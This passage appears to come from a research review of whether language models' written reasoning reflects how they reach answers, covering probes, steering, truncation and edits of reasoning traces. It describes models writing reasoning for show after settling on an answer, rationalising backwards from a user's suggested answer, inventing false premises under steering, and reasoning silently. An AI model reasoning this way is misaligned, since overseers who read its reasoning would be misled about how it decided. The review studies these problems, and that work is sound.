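| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 74.0% | 88.3% | 89.7% | 80.2% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8% | 64.4% | 73.1% | 50.9% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 88.9% | 83.3% | 90.3% | 89.0% | 90.3% |
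| GPT-4o mini | 84.0% | 79.3% | 80.5% | 86.9% | 82.7% |
| All answers pooled | 83.0% | 86.7% | 88.4% | 87.2% | 89.7% |

Banning filler words helped most overall and banning "to be" helped least, the opposite of what the original explanation predicts. The earlier study also found correlations as strong as −0.75 between different models' gains and losses across tasks, but with six models the average correlation was 0.005.

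The surviving finding is that answers were more accurate on average under a ban than without one. This result held when the analysis allowed for repeated answers to the same question, and it hardly changed when answers that broke the ban were included. The bans also made responses shorter on average, so extra steps can't explain the gain. Jehu-Appiah now proposes that any constraint disrupts the model's fluent but shallow habits, and acknowledges forming this idea after seeing the data.

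Even the surviving finding is less general than the paper suggests. The paper states that all six models improved under constraints, but GPT-4o mini did worse under every ban. Most of the benefit came from Sonnet and the two Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro contributed only 182 of its 520 planned answers without a ban and 243 with the filler-word ban, so its 24-point gain may partly reflect which questions it answered.

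The scoring could also have favoured the bans. Sonnet's unconstrained answers to ethical dilemmas averaged about 24 formatting marks, such as bullets and bold headings, compared with 9 to 13 in the other conditions. The scoring software sometimes identified the chosen option by looking for the last letter in bold. If heavy formatting made it misread more of the unconstrained answers, some of the apparent improvement in reasoning would come from answers being easier for the software to read. Checking a sample of answers from each condition by hand would settle this.

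These bans applied to reasoning in the visible response, unlike the instructions in *ReasonIF*, and the models mostly obeyed them. Depending on the model, 79.5% to 98.3% of answers contained no banned filler words. "To be" was much harder to avoid, and it appeared in 45.6% of first attempts.

### Turning the thinking off

Some models let users turn thinking on or off, so researchers can compare the two modes using the same weights and task wording. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) makes this comparison for five Qwen3 models on the 541 prompts of IFEval. A prompt counted as passed only if the response obeyed every instruction in it.

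| Model | Passed, thinking off | Passed, thinking on | Changed from fail to pass | Changed from pass to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5% | 59.0% | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.0% | 70.6% | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.1% | 73.8% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5% | 76.0% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.2% | 73.9% | 4.6% | 6.8% |

Thinking lowered the totals by only 0.6 to 3.5 points, but it changed the result for 10% to 20% of prompts. For Qwen3-14B, the total barely changed, although the result changed for one prompt in ten. The software always picked the most likely token, so random sampling can't explain the changes. But a trivial edit to the prompt might also have changed some results, and without testing that, we can't tell how many of the changes are due to thinking in particular.

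Thinking raised compliance by 5.3 points on instructions that involve counting or planning, such as writing a given number of words or highlighting enough sections. But it lowered compliance by 8.5 points on instructions about exact form, such as avoiding commas or ending with a fixed phrase.

Senthil Kumar sorted the instructions into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split in Qwen3 partly reflects how he chose the groups. The better evidence comes from four of Tencent's Hunyuan models, to which he applied the same groups unchanged. Thinking improved their results on planning by 10.6 to 20.1 points and worsened those on exact form by 5.3 to 9.6 points, even though it improved the overall results of three of the four.

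Much of the loss on exact form probably comes from longer responses, which give the model more chances to use a comma by mistake. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of responses of similar length, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. That comparison leaves out the cases where thinking changed the length most, so it can't show exactly how much of the loss is due to length.

To look for the source of the changes, Senthil Kumar took each case in which the model passed with thinking on and failed with it off, or the reverse. He copied activations on the prompt from the passing run into the failing run, one layer and component at a time, and had the model respond again. At least one copy repaired the failure in 51.9% of the exact-form cases, but in only 30.5% of the planning cases. This would make sense if thinking helps with planning through work done in the trace, which activations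 from the prompt alone can't supply. The comparison is loose, because the copies went from thinking-off runs to thinking-on runs for exact form, and from thinking-on runs to thinking-off runs for planning.

Writing about a rule in the trace did not reliably help the model follow it. Senthil Kumar used a search-relevance model to score how closely some part of each trace matched the instruction. For planning instructions, the score had almost no correlation with success (about 0.02). The average score was highest in the 39 cases where the model followed the instruction when it did not think first but broke it when it did.

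## Has the model already decided before it reasons?

Prescribed reasoning steps can guide a model's answer only if the model hasn't settled on one before it starts to write. Otherwise, the steps may just present the answer it had already chosen. To test this, researchers train probes to predict the final answer from the model's activations just before the first reasoning token. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain some information about the final answer, but it is much harder to show that the model has already decided.

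### Reading the answer before the first step

Cox and colleagues tested five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. These models follow instructions but were not trained to write long reasoning traces. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence about history contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a statement about the order of three objects follows from some clues. The researchers recorded activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning.

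They used 500 questions per task to build each probe and another 500 to test it. With $\mu$ for the average activation before each answer, the probe's direction $w$ and its score $s$ for a new activation $x$ are:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}, \qquad s = \cos(x, w)$$

The probe's success was measured by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random question the model went on to answer "yes" than to a random question it went on to answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

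| Model | Anachronisms | Social rules | Sport | Logical deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 |

On the anachronism questions, the probe for Qwen 2.5 3B must have predicted most of the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. The model got only about 79% of the questions right, so a probe that detected only the correct answer would have had an AUC of roughly 0.8, whereas the actual probe reached 0.996. The models also picked their tokens with some randomness, so their reasoning could have led to a different answer, but on the first two tasks it almost never did.

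Cox and colleagues attribute the weaker probe results on logical deduction to the models working out those answers as they write, since reasoning improved accuracy most on that task. This explanation fits the differences between tasks but not the differences between models. On logical deduction, reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy the most (from 65% to 90%), yet its answers were the easiest to predict beforehand. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its answers were the hardest to predict. Perhaps the weaker models' answers were partly random, so no probe could have predicted them well.

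A low AUC also doesn't show that a model needs its written steps. The probe for the logic task had an AUC of only 0.69, but when the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, Qwen 2.5 3B still gave the correct answer to all 50 of the tested questions it had answered correctly with reasoning. The model may work out such an answer only when it has to give one, which is too late for a probe placed before the reasoning to detect.

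### Steering towards the opposite answer

Cox and colleagues then used steering to test whether this early signal affects the answer. On questions a model had answered correctly, they added the probe's direction to its activations at every token it generated, to push "yes" answers towards "no" and vice versa. As a control, they added a random direction of the same size, at right angles to the probe's.

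The probe's direction flipped more answers than the random one for every model and task. At high strengths, the random direction still flipped up to about half of the answers, as expected if the model was so damaged that it began to guess. The difference between the two directions was clearest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, because random pushes disturbed these larger models less.

The steered models often wrote false statements that supported the new answer. One wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the reasoning stayed true but the conclusion didn't follow from it. Gemma 2 2B wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that they were.

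Cox and colleagues argue that the invented premises show the model reasoning competently towards an imposed answer, rather than breaking down, but this is true of only some responses. In a random sample of 200 steered responses, a model judge found that 54% had false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Only 24% had false premises and a conclusion that did follow. A good deal of the steered text was incoherent, and one model under strong steering defended an answer with the word "choyevness". The coherent responses show that a model can invent premises to support an answer when steered, but not how often it does so without steering.

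The early answers were also less firm than the probes suggest. Misleading reasoning changed more than half of the anachronism answers in every model, and between 10% and 54% of the correct answers on the other tasks.

Cox and colleagues also tested one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and on every task steering flipped barely more answers than the random direction did. They suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write because their training rewards traces that lead to good answers. The method might instead explain these weak results. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought this design would require a different technique.

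### Deciding whether to call a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied how models decide whether to call a software tool, such as a weather lookup. The models received a user's request and a list of available tools. The main experiments used two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks, When2Call and a set built from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL).

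Probes applied just before the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would call a tool. Their AUC was above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark combinations and above 0.90 in the fourth. These early predictions agreed with the probe's predictions at the end of the trace over 80% of the time, which is well short of certainty. The high AUC makes the early decision look firmer than it is, because AUC only measures how well a probe ranks examples.

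Some of this success may come from the probe detecting whether the listed tools could serve the request, rather than what the model had decided. The BFCL set combined requests that none of the listed tools could serve with simple requests that they could. A competent model will usually call a tool only when one fits the request, so a probe that detected only this fit would still predict the model's behavior well. Testing the probe only on requests where the model made the wrong choice could rule this out.

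The predictions got worse once the model started to reason, were worst about 5% of the way into the trace, and were nearly perfect by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues think that reasoning introduces uncertainty. But each of their probes reads the activations at a single token, and early in a trace that token may belong to a routine phrase such as "the user is asking". The information could still be available at earlier tokens, which the model can attend to at any time. A study of longer traces supports this possibility: single-token probes performed near chance, while probes that combined many tokens worked well.

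For the steering experiments, the researchers used 100 examples for each direction of change. These are the shares of decisions that flipped at the highest strength:

| Model and benchmark | Stopped calling a tool | Started calling a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

(The abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%, but the lowest figure at this strength is 11%.) A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task, with activations of similar size, flipped no decisions. This is a more convincing control than the random directions in the other study, which flipped many answers.

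In one example, a user wrote "play baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play songs. With steering, it wrote in its reasoning that the tool was for volume but that the user might want to play the song anyway, and concluded that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100".

Two model judges compared the steered and unsteered responses. They agreed on 58 of the cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call, and in 53 of those they found invented facts, settings or intentions. When steering made it stop calling tools, it typically hedged more. The difference probably arises because a model has to make something up to call a tool without the necessary information, but needs only a reason for doubt to avoid a call. For instance, when a model was asked to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton, its reasoning treated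 the missing state name as a problem, and it responded with a request for more details.

Esakkiraja and colleagues present these results as evidence that the models decide first and think afterwards. However, steering worked better when Qwen3-4B could think. With thinking turned off, the rates on When2Call fell from 49% to 18% and from 62% to 29%, and the rates on BFCL fell from 26% to 20% and from 53% to 27%. If the trace only reported a decision already made, removing it should make little difference. Since the researchers kept steering while the model wrote, a more natural explanation is that steering changed the reasoning slightly at each token, and the altered reasoning then helped change the decision.

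### Traces that continue after the answer is settled

A model may also settle on an answer partway through its trace but keep writing as if the question were open. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this behavior, called performative reasoning, in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used two sets of four-option questions: a corrected version of MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science problems.

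The study compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an incomplete trace. A probe combined the activations from all the tokens so far. Forced answering cut the trace off and made the reasoning model choose an option immediately. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial trace and reported which answer the text indicated, or "N/A" if there was none.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the text reader caught up only later. On GPQA, all three started near chance and improved together, at least for R1. Boppana and colleagues summarise this by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rises over the trace:

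$$\text{gap} = |\Delta \text{probe accuracy} - \Delta \text{reader accuracy}|$$

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% over a trace while the reader's rises from 35% to 95%. The changes are 0.10 and 0.60, so the gap is 0.50. If both rise from 30% to 80%, the gap is zero. The researchers smoothed the curves, computed both slopes in short segments of the trace, and averaged the differences.

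| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For R1, the contrast between the two sets is very large. For GPT-OSS, the gap on the harder questions is still about half as large as on the easier ones, so difficulty alone doesn't make reasoning genuine. The same pattern appeared across model sizes. On MMLU, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter relative of R1 started near chance, presumably because the smaller model had learned fewer of the answers.

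One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted R1's answer with over 90% confidence from the first step, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. This looks like theatre, and the misleading part is R1's claim to be still searching. A large gap between the probe and the reader doesn't prove pretence by itself, because the reader can only report an answer that the text has indicated, and a good textbook solution also leaves its answer until the end.

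Boppana and colleagues also estimated how much of its reasoning trace R1 could skip. When they stopped the trace once the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer, they kept 97% of R1's accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half of the tokens, though the abstract gives a saving of 30%. So even on GPQA, where the reasoning seems genuine, a substantial part of the trace comes after the answer has become fairly clear.

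Visible changes of mind are a sign of real uncertainty, but a weak one. The researchers had Gemini mark steps where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. These made up 2.0% of steps in the 215 of 522 MMLU traces where the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% in the other traces. The abstract's claim that these moments occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in belief is too strong, since confident traces still contained them at nearly half the rate of the others.

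These steps also don't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often shortly after a shift in the prediction as at other times, but this didn't happen on GPQA. In GPT-OSS, the written reconsideration tended to come before the shift. The results varied a lot with the length of the window and the size of the shift. Individual examples can be clearer: when R1 answered a question about the output of a line of Python, it identified the version as Python 3 at step 38, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

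### A step-by-step measure of commitment

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, applied a similar idea to nine open-weight models and seven benchmarks. They used the logit lens, which passes a model's intermediate activations directly to its output stage to show which token they make most likely. At the end of each reasoning step, they counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text.

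These two indicators agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. The researchers call 58.0% of the roughly 168,000 detected mismatches "confabulated steps", meaning that the probability barely changed while the text continued. They interpret these steps as text the model writes after it has committed to an answer. Replacing the text of these steps left final-answer accuracy almost unchanged. Cutting the trace at one of them gave an accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step.

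The measure has a serious weakness, because it tracks the correct answer instead of the one the model gives. A model that is wrong throughout and never considers the right answer scores as perfectly aligned. The measure may also miss commitment to a correct answer, because the logit lens favors tokens that are likely to come next, and after "so the total is 285." the next token is rarely another 285. The indicator would then stay low and steady even though the text contains the answer, a pattern that also fits the description of a confabulated step. Cutting or replacing the text at that point would do little harm, because the answer is already in the text.

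Two of the paper's results suggest that this problem is common. The paper's detector for premature convergence looks for cases where the probability settles on the answer at least two steps before the text states it, and it did not flag 85% of the confabulated steps. Across models and benchmarks, the alignment score also had almost no correlation (0.05) with a separate measure of early commitment. Some traces do show the pattern clearly. On one GPQA question, for example, Qwen 3.5 9B settled on the answer by the second step but kept exploring in writing. Still, the 58% figure is not a good estimate of how often models reason for show.

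This may also explain an apparent conflict with the other studies. Li and colleagues found that reasoning improved accuracy most where alignment was lowest (a correlation of −0.42, which depends heavily on one planning benchmark). Cox and colleagues and Boppana and colleagues could read answers earliest on tasks where reasoning was least useful. These findings are compatible if low alignment doesn't mean early commitment.

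To test whether the answer signal has any influence, Li and colleagues altered the activations $h$ along the direction $d$ that corresponds to the answer's token:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot d)\,d$$

With α = 1, the formula removes the signal along this direction entirely. With α = 10, it reverses the signal and makes it nine times as large. They tried α = 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported whichever had the largest effect. The largest effect was in a 32-billion-parameter version of R1, where the intervention changed whether the answer was correct in 11 of 20 cases (55%). Pushing a model away from a word unsurprisingly makes it less likely to write that word, so the test provides little evidence about when the model chose it.

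### What circuit tracing adds

A probe can show that a model contains information about its answer, but not where that information came from. Circuit tracing is meant to show this. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes how researchers train components that are easier to interpret to imitate parts of the original model, then substitute them for those parts to build a replacement model. They can then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how individual computational steps contribute to the output.

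In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. Their arithmetic examples include three cases in which the written reasoning can look equally credible: in one, the model performs the calculation it writes down; in another, it makes up the result; and in the third, it works backwards from an answer the user has suggested.

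The case where the model works backwards is the most relevant to timing. Suppose a user asks for three times some quantity that is hard to compute, and says they got 12. A model working backwards divides 12 by 3, writes that the hard quantity is 4, and then multiplies 4 by 3 to get 12. An attribution graph can reveal this by showing that the 4 came from the user's 12 rather than from computing the hard quantity. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) report that probes can predict this kind of rationalising before the model has written any reasoning.

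So circuit tracing can separate cases that a probe would treat alike. It provides detailed evidence about individual prompts but can't show how often each case occurs. The graphs also describe the replacement model, so researchers have to check that the original model behaves the same way.

A model can make an early choice without rationalising. Esakkiraja and colleagues mention another finding from Lindsey and colleagues, that Claude plans a rhyming word before writing the line that leads up to it. Picking the rhyme first is a sensible way to write a poem, and the words that follow depend on that choice.

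A model may also have done some reasoning before it writes anything. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed a technique called the Jacobian lens to identify the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does so. They call these representations the J-space and report that it can carry intermediate steps of reasoning that the model doesn't write out. For example, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to retrieve the country's capital, currency or continent.

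According to Anthropic, patterns in the J-space causally affect how well Claude does on such tasks. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally and recalled simple facts, but lost what the company calls its higher-order cognitive functions. An answer that exists before the first written word could therefore come from several silent steps, such as going from a landmark to its country and then to that country's currency. Pre-commitment would mean that the written reasoning came too late to produce the answer, but it wouldn't rule out earlier, unwritten reasoning.

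### What remains when a model may not write its reasoning

In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) looked for silent reasoning by prompting models to answer GSM8K problems without visible reasoning. They tested two versions of Qwen3-4B, one trained to follow instructions and one trained to reason. The instruction-following version mostly obeyed, writing 24 tokens on average. The reasoning version averaged 575, even though the researchers capped its responses at 1,024.

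For a true answer-only condition, the reasoning version was given a thinking section that was already closed, and it answered in about six tokens. In the main test of 50 GSM8K problems, it solved 14% this way and 40% when it wrote out its steps. The instruction-following version solved 20% without written steps and 40% with them. Guessing would almost never produce the right number, so both models can do some of these calculations without writing anything down. How much accuracy they lose by skipping the steps is less certain, because 40% is suspiciously low for written solutions. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo did far better in Tam and colleagues' plain-text test, so a token limit or the scoring software may have greatly lowered these models' scores.

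The paper's main result is a score for hidden reasoning. The researchers gave each model a neutral prompt that neither asked for steps nor forbade them, and measured six features of its behavior, such as how uncertain it was about each token and whether it gave the same answer to a reworded question. The score is the difference between two distances:

$$\text{score} = D(\text{neutral, answer only}) - D(\text{neutral, written steps})$$

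A positive score means the model behaved under the neutral prompt more like it does when it writes out steps. The length-corrected scores on GSM8K were +1.87 for the reasoning version and +1.41 for the other.

Singh and colleagues say that this is consistent with hidden reasoning but doesn't prove it. A more basic problem is that the neutral prompt lets the models reason in their visible responses. On a second benchmark, of yes-or-no questions, the median response to the neutral prompt was 254 tokens for the instruction-following version and 1,012 for the reasoning version, even though the latter's thinking section was closed. On GSM8K, too, the neutral responses were closer in length to the written solutions than to bare answers. A positive score may therefore mean only that models write out their reasoning when allowed to. A test for silent reasoning would have to compare answers of equal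 length with and without an intervention on the model's internal state. The J-space experiments come closer to this.

### Does a prediction show a decision?

The main objection to all the probing results is that a probe may predict the model's answer even if the model hasn't settled on an answer before reasoning. Suppose 95% of the traces a model could write for some question end in "yes". A probe that detects this kind of question can predict "yes" beforehand and be right 95% of the time, even if the model works out its answer afresh in every trace.

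The objection is strongest for tasks where a quick impression of the question is a good guide to the answer. For example, "keeping things clean" sounds acceptable, and a request for a song doesn't match a tool for volume. When Cox and colleagues checked which words their probe directions corresponded to, they found general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms. They accept that the probes probably detect such an impression, but call it a pre-committed answer because they consider it enough to determine what the model says. The experiments with misleading reasoning show that the impression is often not enough to determine the answer.

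The objection that the probe, rather than the model, works out the answer is weaker for questions that require calculation, because a simple linear probe can't do the calculation. If it could read an answer such as "285" from the activations before the model had written a single step, the model would almost certainly have computed that answer already. But early prediction is least successful on these questions. Predictions were poor on logical deduction, and on GPQA they started near chance.

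Forced answers are better evidence than probes in one respect, because the model itself produces them. If R1 is made to answer after the first few lines of a trace and gives the same answer it gives at the end, it clearly didn't need the rest of the trace to reach that answer. But it may still have been able to change its answer if the trace had continued differently. A model is committed only if it would give the same answer across the traces it might write.

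Steering answers part of the objection, because it can show that a direction influences the outcome as well as predicting it. It doesn't do this equally well for every result:

| Finding | What the intervention did | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Early answers in five small models (Cox and colleagues) | Flipped more answers than a random direction | The direction influences the answer, possibly only at the last few tokens |
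| Early answers in GPT-OSS 20B (Cox and colleagues) | Flipped hardly more than a random direction | Prediction only |
| Tool calls in Qwen3-4B, and in GLM on BFCL (Esakkiraja and colleagues) | Flipped 26% to 79%, against 0% for an unrelated direction | The direction influences the decision |
| Tool calls in GLM on When2Call (Esakkiraja and colleagues) | Flipped 11% to 21% | A weak influence |
| Early answers in R1 and GPT-OSS 120B (Boppana and colleagues) | No steering, but forced answers | The model could already answer |
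| Commitment at each step (Li and colleagues) | Removed or reversed the answer's direction | An influence on the answer's wording, but not on its timing |

Even the strongest of these results doesn't establish that the model had decided before it reasoned. Cox and colleagues and Esakkiraja and colleagues both built their steering directions from activations recorded before the reasoning, but applied them throughout the reasoning and the answer. The steering could therefore have changed the answer whatever the model had decided beforehand. Cox and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that a future experiment stop the steering before the final answer.

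A stricter test would change the activations only at the last token before the reasoning, then let the model write without further intervention. If the answer still flipped, the state at that token would have a strong influence on what followed. One could then sample a hundred traces from each state, original and altered, and count how many ended in each answer. If nearly all of the altered traces reached the new answer by different arguments, that would be strong evidence that the model had decided before it reasoned. If they split between the answers, the starting state would only make one answer more likely, and the written reasoning would still help determine the result.

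## Does the answer depend on the steps that were written?

Researchers test whether an answer depends on the written steps by changing those steps and checking whether the answer changes too. These experiments work on the text, whereas researchers use probes and steering to examine a model's internal state.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues set the pattern for these experiments in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They gave a 175-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions from eight tasks and collected 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards.

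### Cutting chains short and planting mistakes

Lanham and colleagues ran two tests of whether a model's answer depends on the chain of reasoning it writes. In one, they cut the chain off after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer. In the other, they had another model rewrite one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued the chain from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When the mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 20% of 30%, got 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

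Each task's score is how often the answer differed from the one the model gave after its full chain of thought, averaged over the places where the chain was cut or altered. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Task | Chain cut short | Mistake planted | Accuracy gained by writing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 point |
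| MMLU (broad exam) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 points |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 points |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 points |

How much the answers depended on the written steps varied a great deal between tasks, and greater dependence did not always mean greater accuracy. On LogiQA, the steps changed many answers but barely raised accuracy, so they must have introduced nearly as many errors as they corrected.

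Planted mistakes changed more answers than cuts did, which makes sense because a mistake can mislead the model, while a cut only removes information. But the model also resampled the rest of the chain after each mistake, so some answers would have changed even without one. Regenerating the chain from the same point with no mistake would show how many.

Models seem to depend on their steps most when they can't answer without them. On seven of the eight tasks, writing out steps changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, it changed more answers when there were more numbers to add.

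An imposed structure can also make a model's answer depend more on the steps it writes. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), corrupting an ordinary chain of thought changed 9.6% of answers. The figure was 28.7% when the model had to break the question into subquestions, and 33.6% when it also answered each subquestion in a separate context.

### How much of the effect comes from the answer line?

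Worked solutions in mathematics benchmarks often end with a line such as "The answer is 24". If a researcher corrupts the end of a solution, the model may give a wrong answer simply because it copied that line. Garcia (2026) tested this in *The Last Word Often Wins* on open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B finished solutions to GSM8K problems and corrupted the first, middle or last third by changing numbers and swapping operations. Corrupting the last third lowered accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third did not lower it. Garcia then removed only the answer line from the solutions. Without that line, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%.

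A second experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately, with 300 problems in each condition:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

Garcia's conclusion that the answer line matters far more than the reasoning holds when the answer line is correct, since bad reasoning then lowers accuracy by only 5 points. But when the line is wrong, correct reasoning raises accuracy from 2% to 40%, so the reasoning does affect the model's answer when the two conflict.

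The effect also depends on the model and on how the wrong answer is presented. Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong line in all 200 problems when it was strongly worded and in 59 of 100 when it was plainly worded. The 32-billion-parameter version followed the plainly worded line in only 1 of 100. Size isn't the only factor, because Qwen3-14B followed the wrong line 48% of the time and Qwen 2.5-14B only 6%. When Garcia moved the wrong answer to a header above the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it only 2% of the time.

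A model that can copy its answer from a finished solution may still need the steps when writing its own. Garcia also interrupted two Qwen models partway through their own solutions and asked for the answer. After one step, the models could give fewer than 5% of the answers they eventually got right, and their accuracy rose as they wrote more.

These results weaken claims that the last steps of a chain matter most, at least when the chain states its answer there. Garcia presents one of the experiments as a re-analysis of Lanham and colleagues' protocol, but Garcia corrupted finished solutions, whereas Lanham and colleagues let the model rewrite everything after the mistake, including the answer line. Lanham and colleagues had also noticed that chains almost always end by stating the answer, so in another test they reworded only the beginnings of chains.

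Their comparison between tasks therefore mostly holds. The problem is more likely to affect the shape of their truncation curves. On AQuA, partial chains rarely led to the original answer until the last two sentences, where the chain would normally state it. Cox and colleagues' misleading reasoning may have the same problem as the shuffled chains, if it contained an answer to copy.

### Editing an imposed checklist

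One advantage of the experiments by Somov and colleagues is that a filled-in checklist usually has no answer line to copy. They also chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate structure into a decision, so each edit to that structure implies exactly one correct result.

| Benchmark | What the model writes before deciding | How the researchers edit it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
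| RiceChem | True-or-false rubric items for a student's chemistry answer | Flip an item | The score changes to the new number of true items |
| AVeriTeC | Yes-or-no answers to questions about a claim | Flip answers | The verdict on the claim flips |
| TabFact | A query that checks a statement against a table | Swap columns or operators | The verdict on the statement flips |
| CRUXEval | The value of each variable as a short Python function runs | Change a value | The function's output changes |

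(TabFact is a partial exception on the answer line, since every query has to end in "=True" or "=False", which a model might copy.)

In one RiceChem example, a student explains why it takes far more energy to remove the fifth electron from a silicon atom than the third or fourth. Qwen3-8B filled in the rubric and gave the student's answer 7 points. The researchers then flipped the rubric's seventh item.

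| Rubric item, shortened | Model's mark | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions reduced repulsion between electrons | True | True |
| Links this to lower potential energy | True | True |
| Third and fourth electrons feel the same core charge | True | True |
| Third and fourth electrons come from the same shell and radius | True | True |
| Fifth electron feels a higher core charge | True | True |
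| Fifth electron comes from a smaller radius | True | True |
| Correctly relates potential energy to ionization energy | True | False |
| Partially relates potential energy to ionization energy | False | False |
| Grade | 7 | 6 |

They left the question and the student's answer unchanged, inserted the edited rubric as if the model had written it, and stopped at the words "Final grade". The model wrote 6. If it had judged the student's answer directly, without relying on the rubric, it would have written 7 again.

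The experiment covered 12 open-weight models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, with Qwen3's thinking mode turned off. When a model's structure was correct, the researchers introduced a change like this one. When it was wrong, they replaced it with the correct version. These are averages over the 12 models:

| Benchmark | Decision matched the model's own structure | Decision matched the edited structure | Both |
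|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| AVeriTeC | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| TabFact | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| CRUXEval | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues focus on the gap between the first and last columns of figures, which they report as about 18 to 23 points on three of the benchmarks. That gap overstates the harm done by editing. Suppose a model adds up a rubric correctly 80% of the time, whether or not someone has edited it, and its errors are independent. It will be right both before and after an edit in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases, which produces a 16-point gap even though editing made no difference.

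Comparing the first two columns is fairer, and it shows that editing lowered agreement by about 6 points on RiceChem and about 15 on AVeriTeC and CRUXEval, while agreement rose on TabFact. Much of the problem is that the decisions often didn't follow from the structures in the first place. Some of those failures may be formatting problems. For instance, Llama 3.2 3B scored zero on every TabFact measure.

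CRUXEval has the clearest cases of models ignoring an edit. In one example, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace should record the intermediate value 4, and the output is 8. If someone changes the 4 to a 7, a model that relies on the trace should answer 14. But the code and the input are still in the prompt, so a capable model can run the function again and answer 8. The answers of the largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched its own traces 74% of the time but matched edited traces only 17% of the time.

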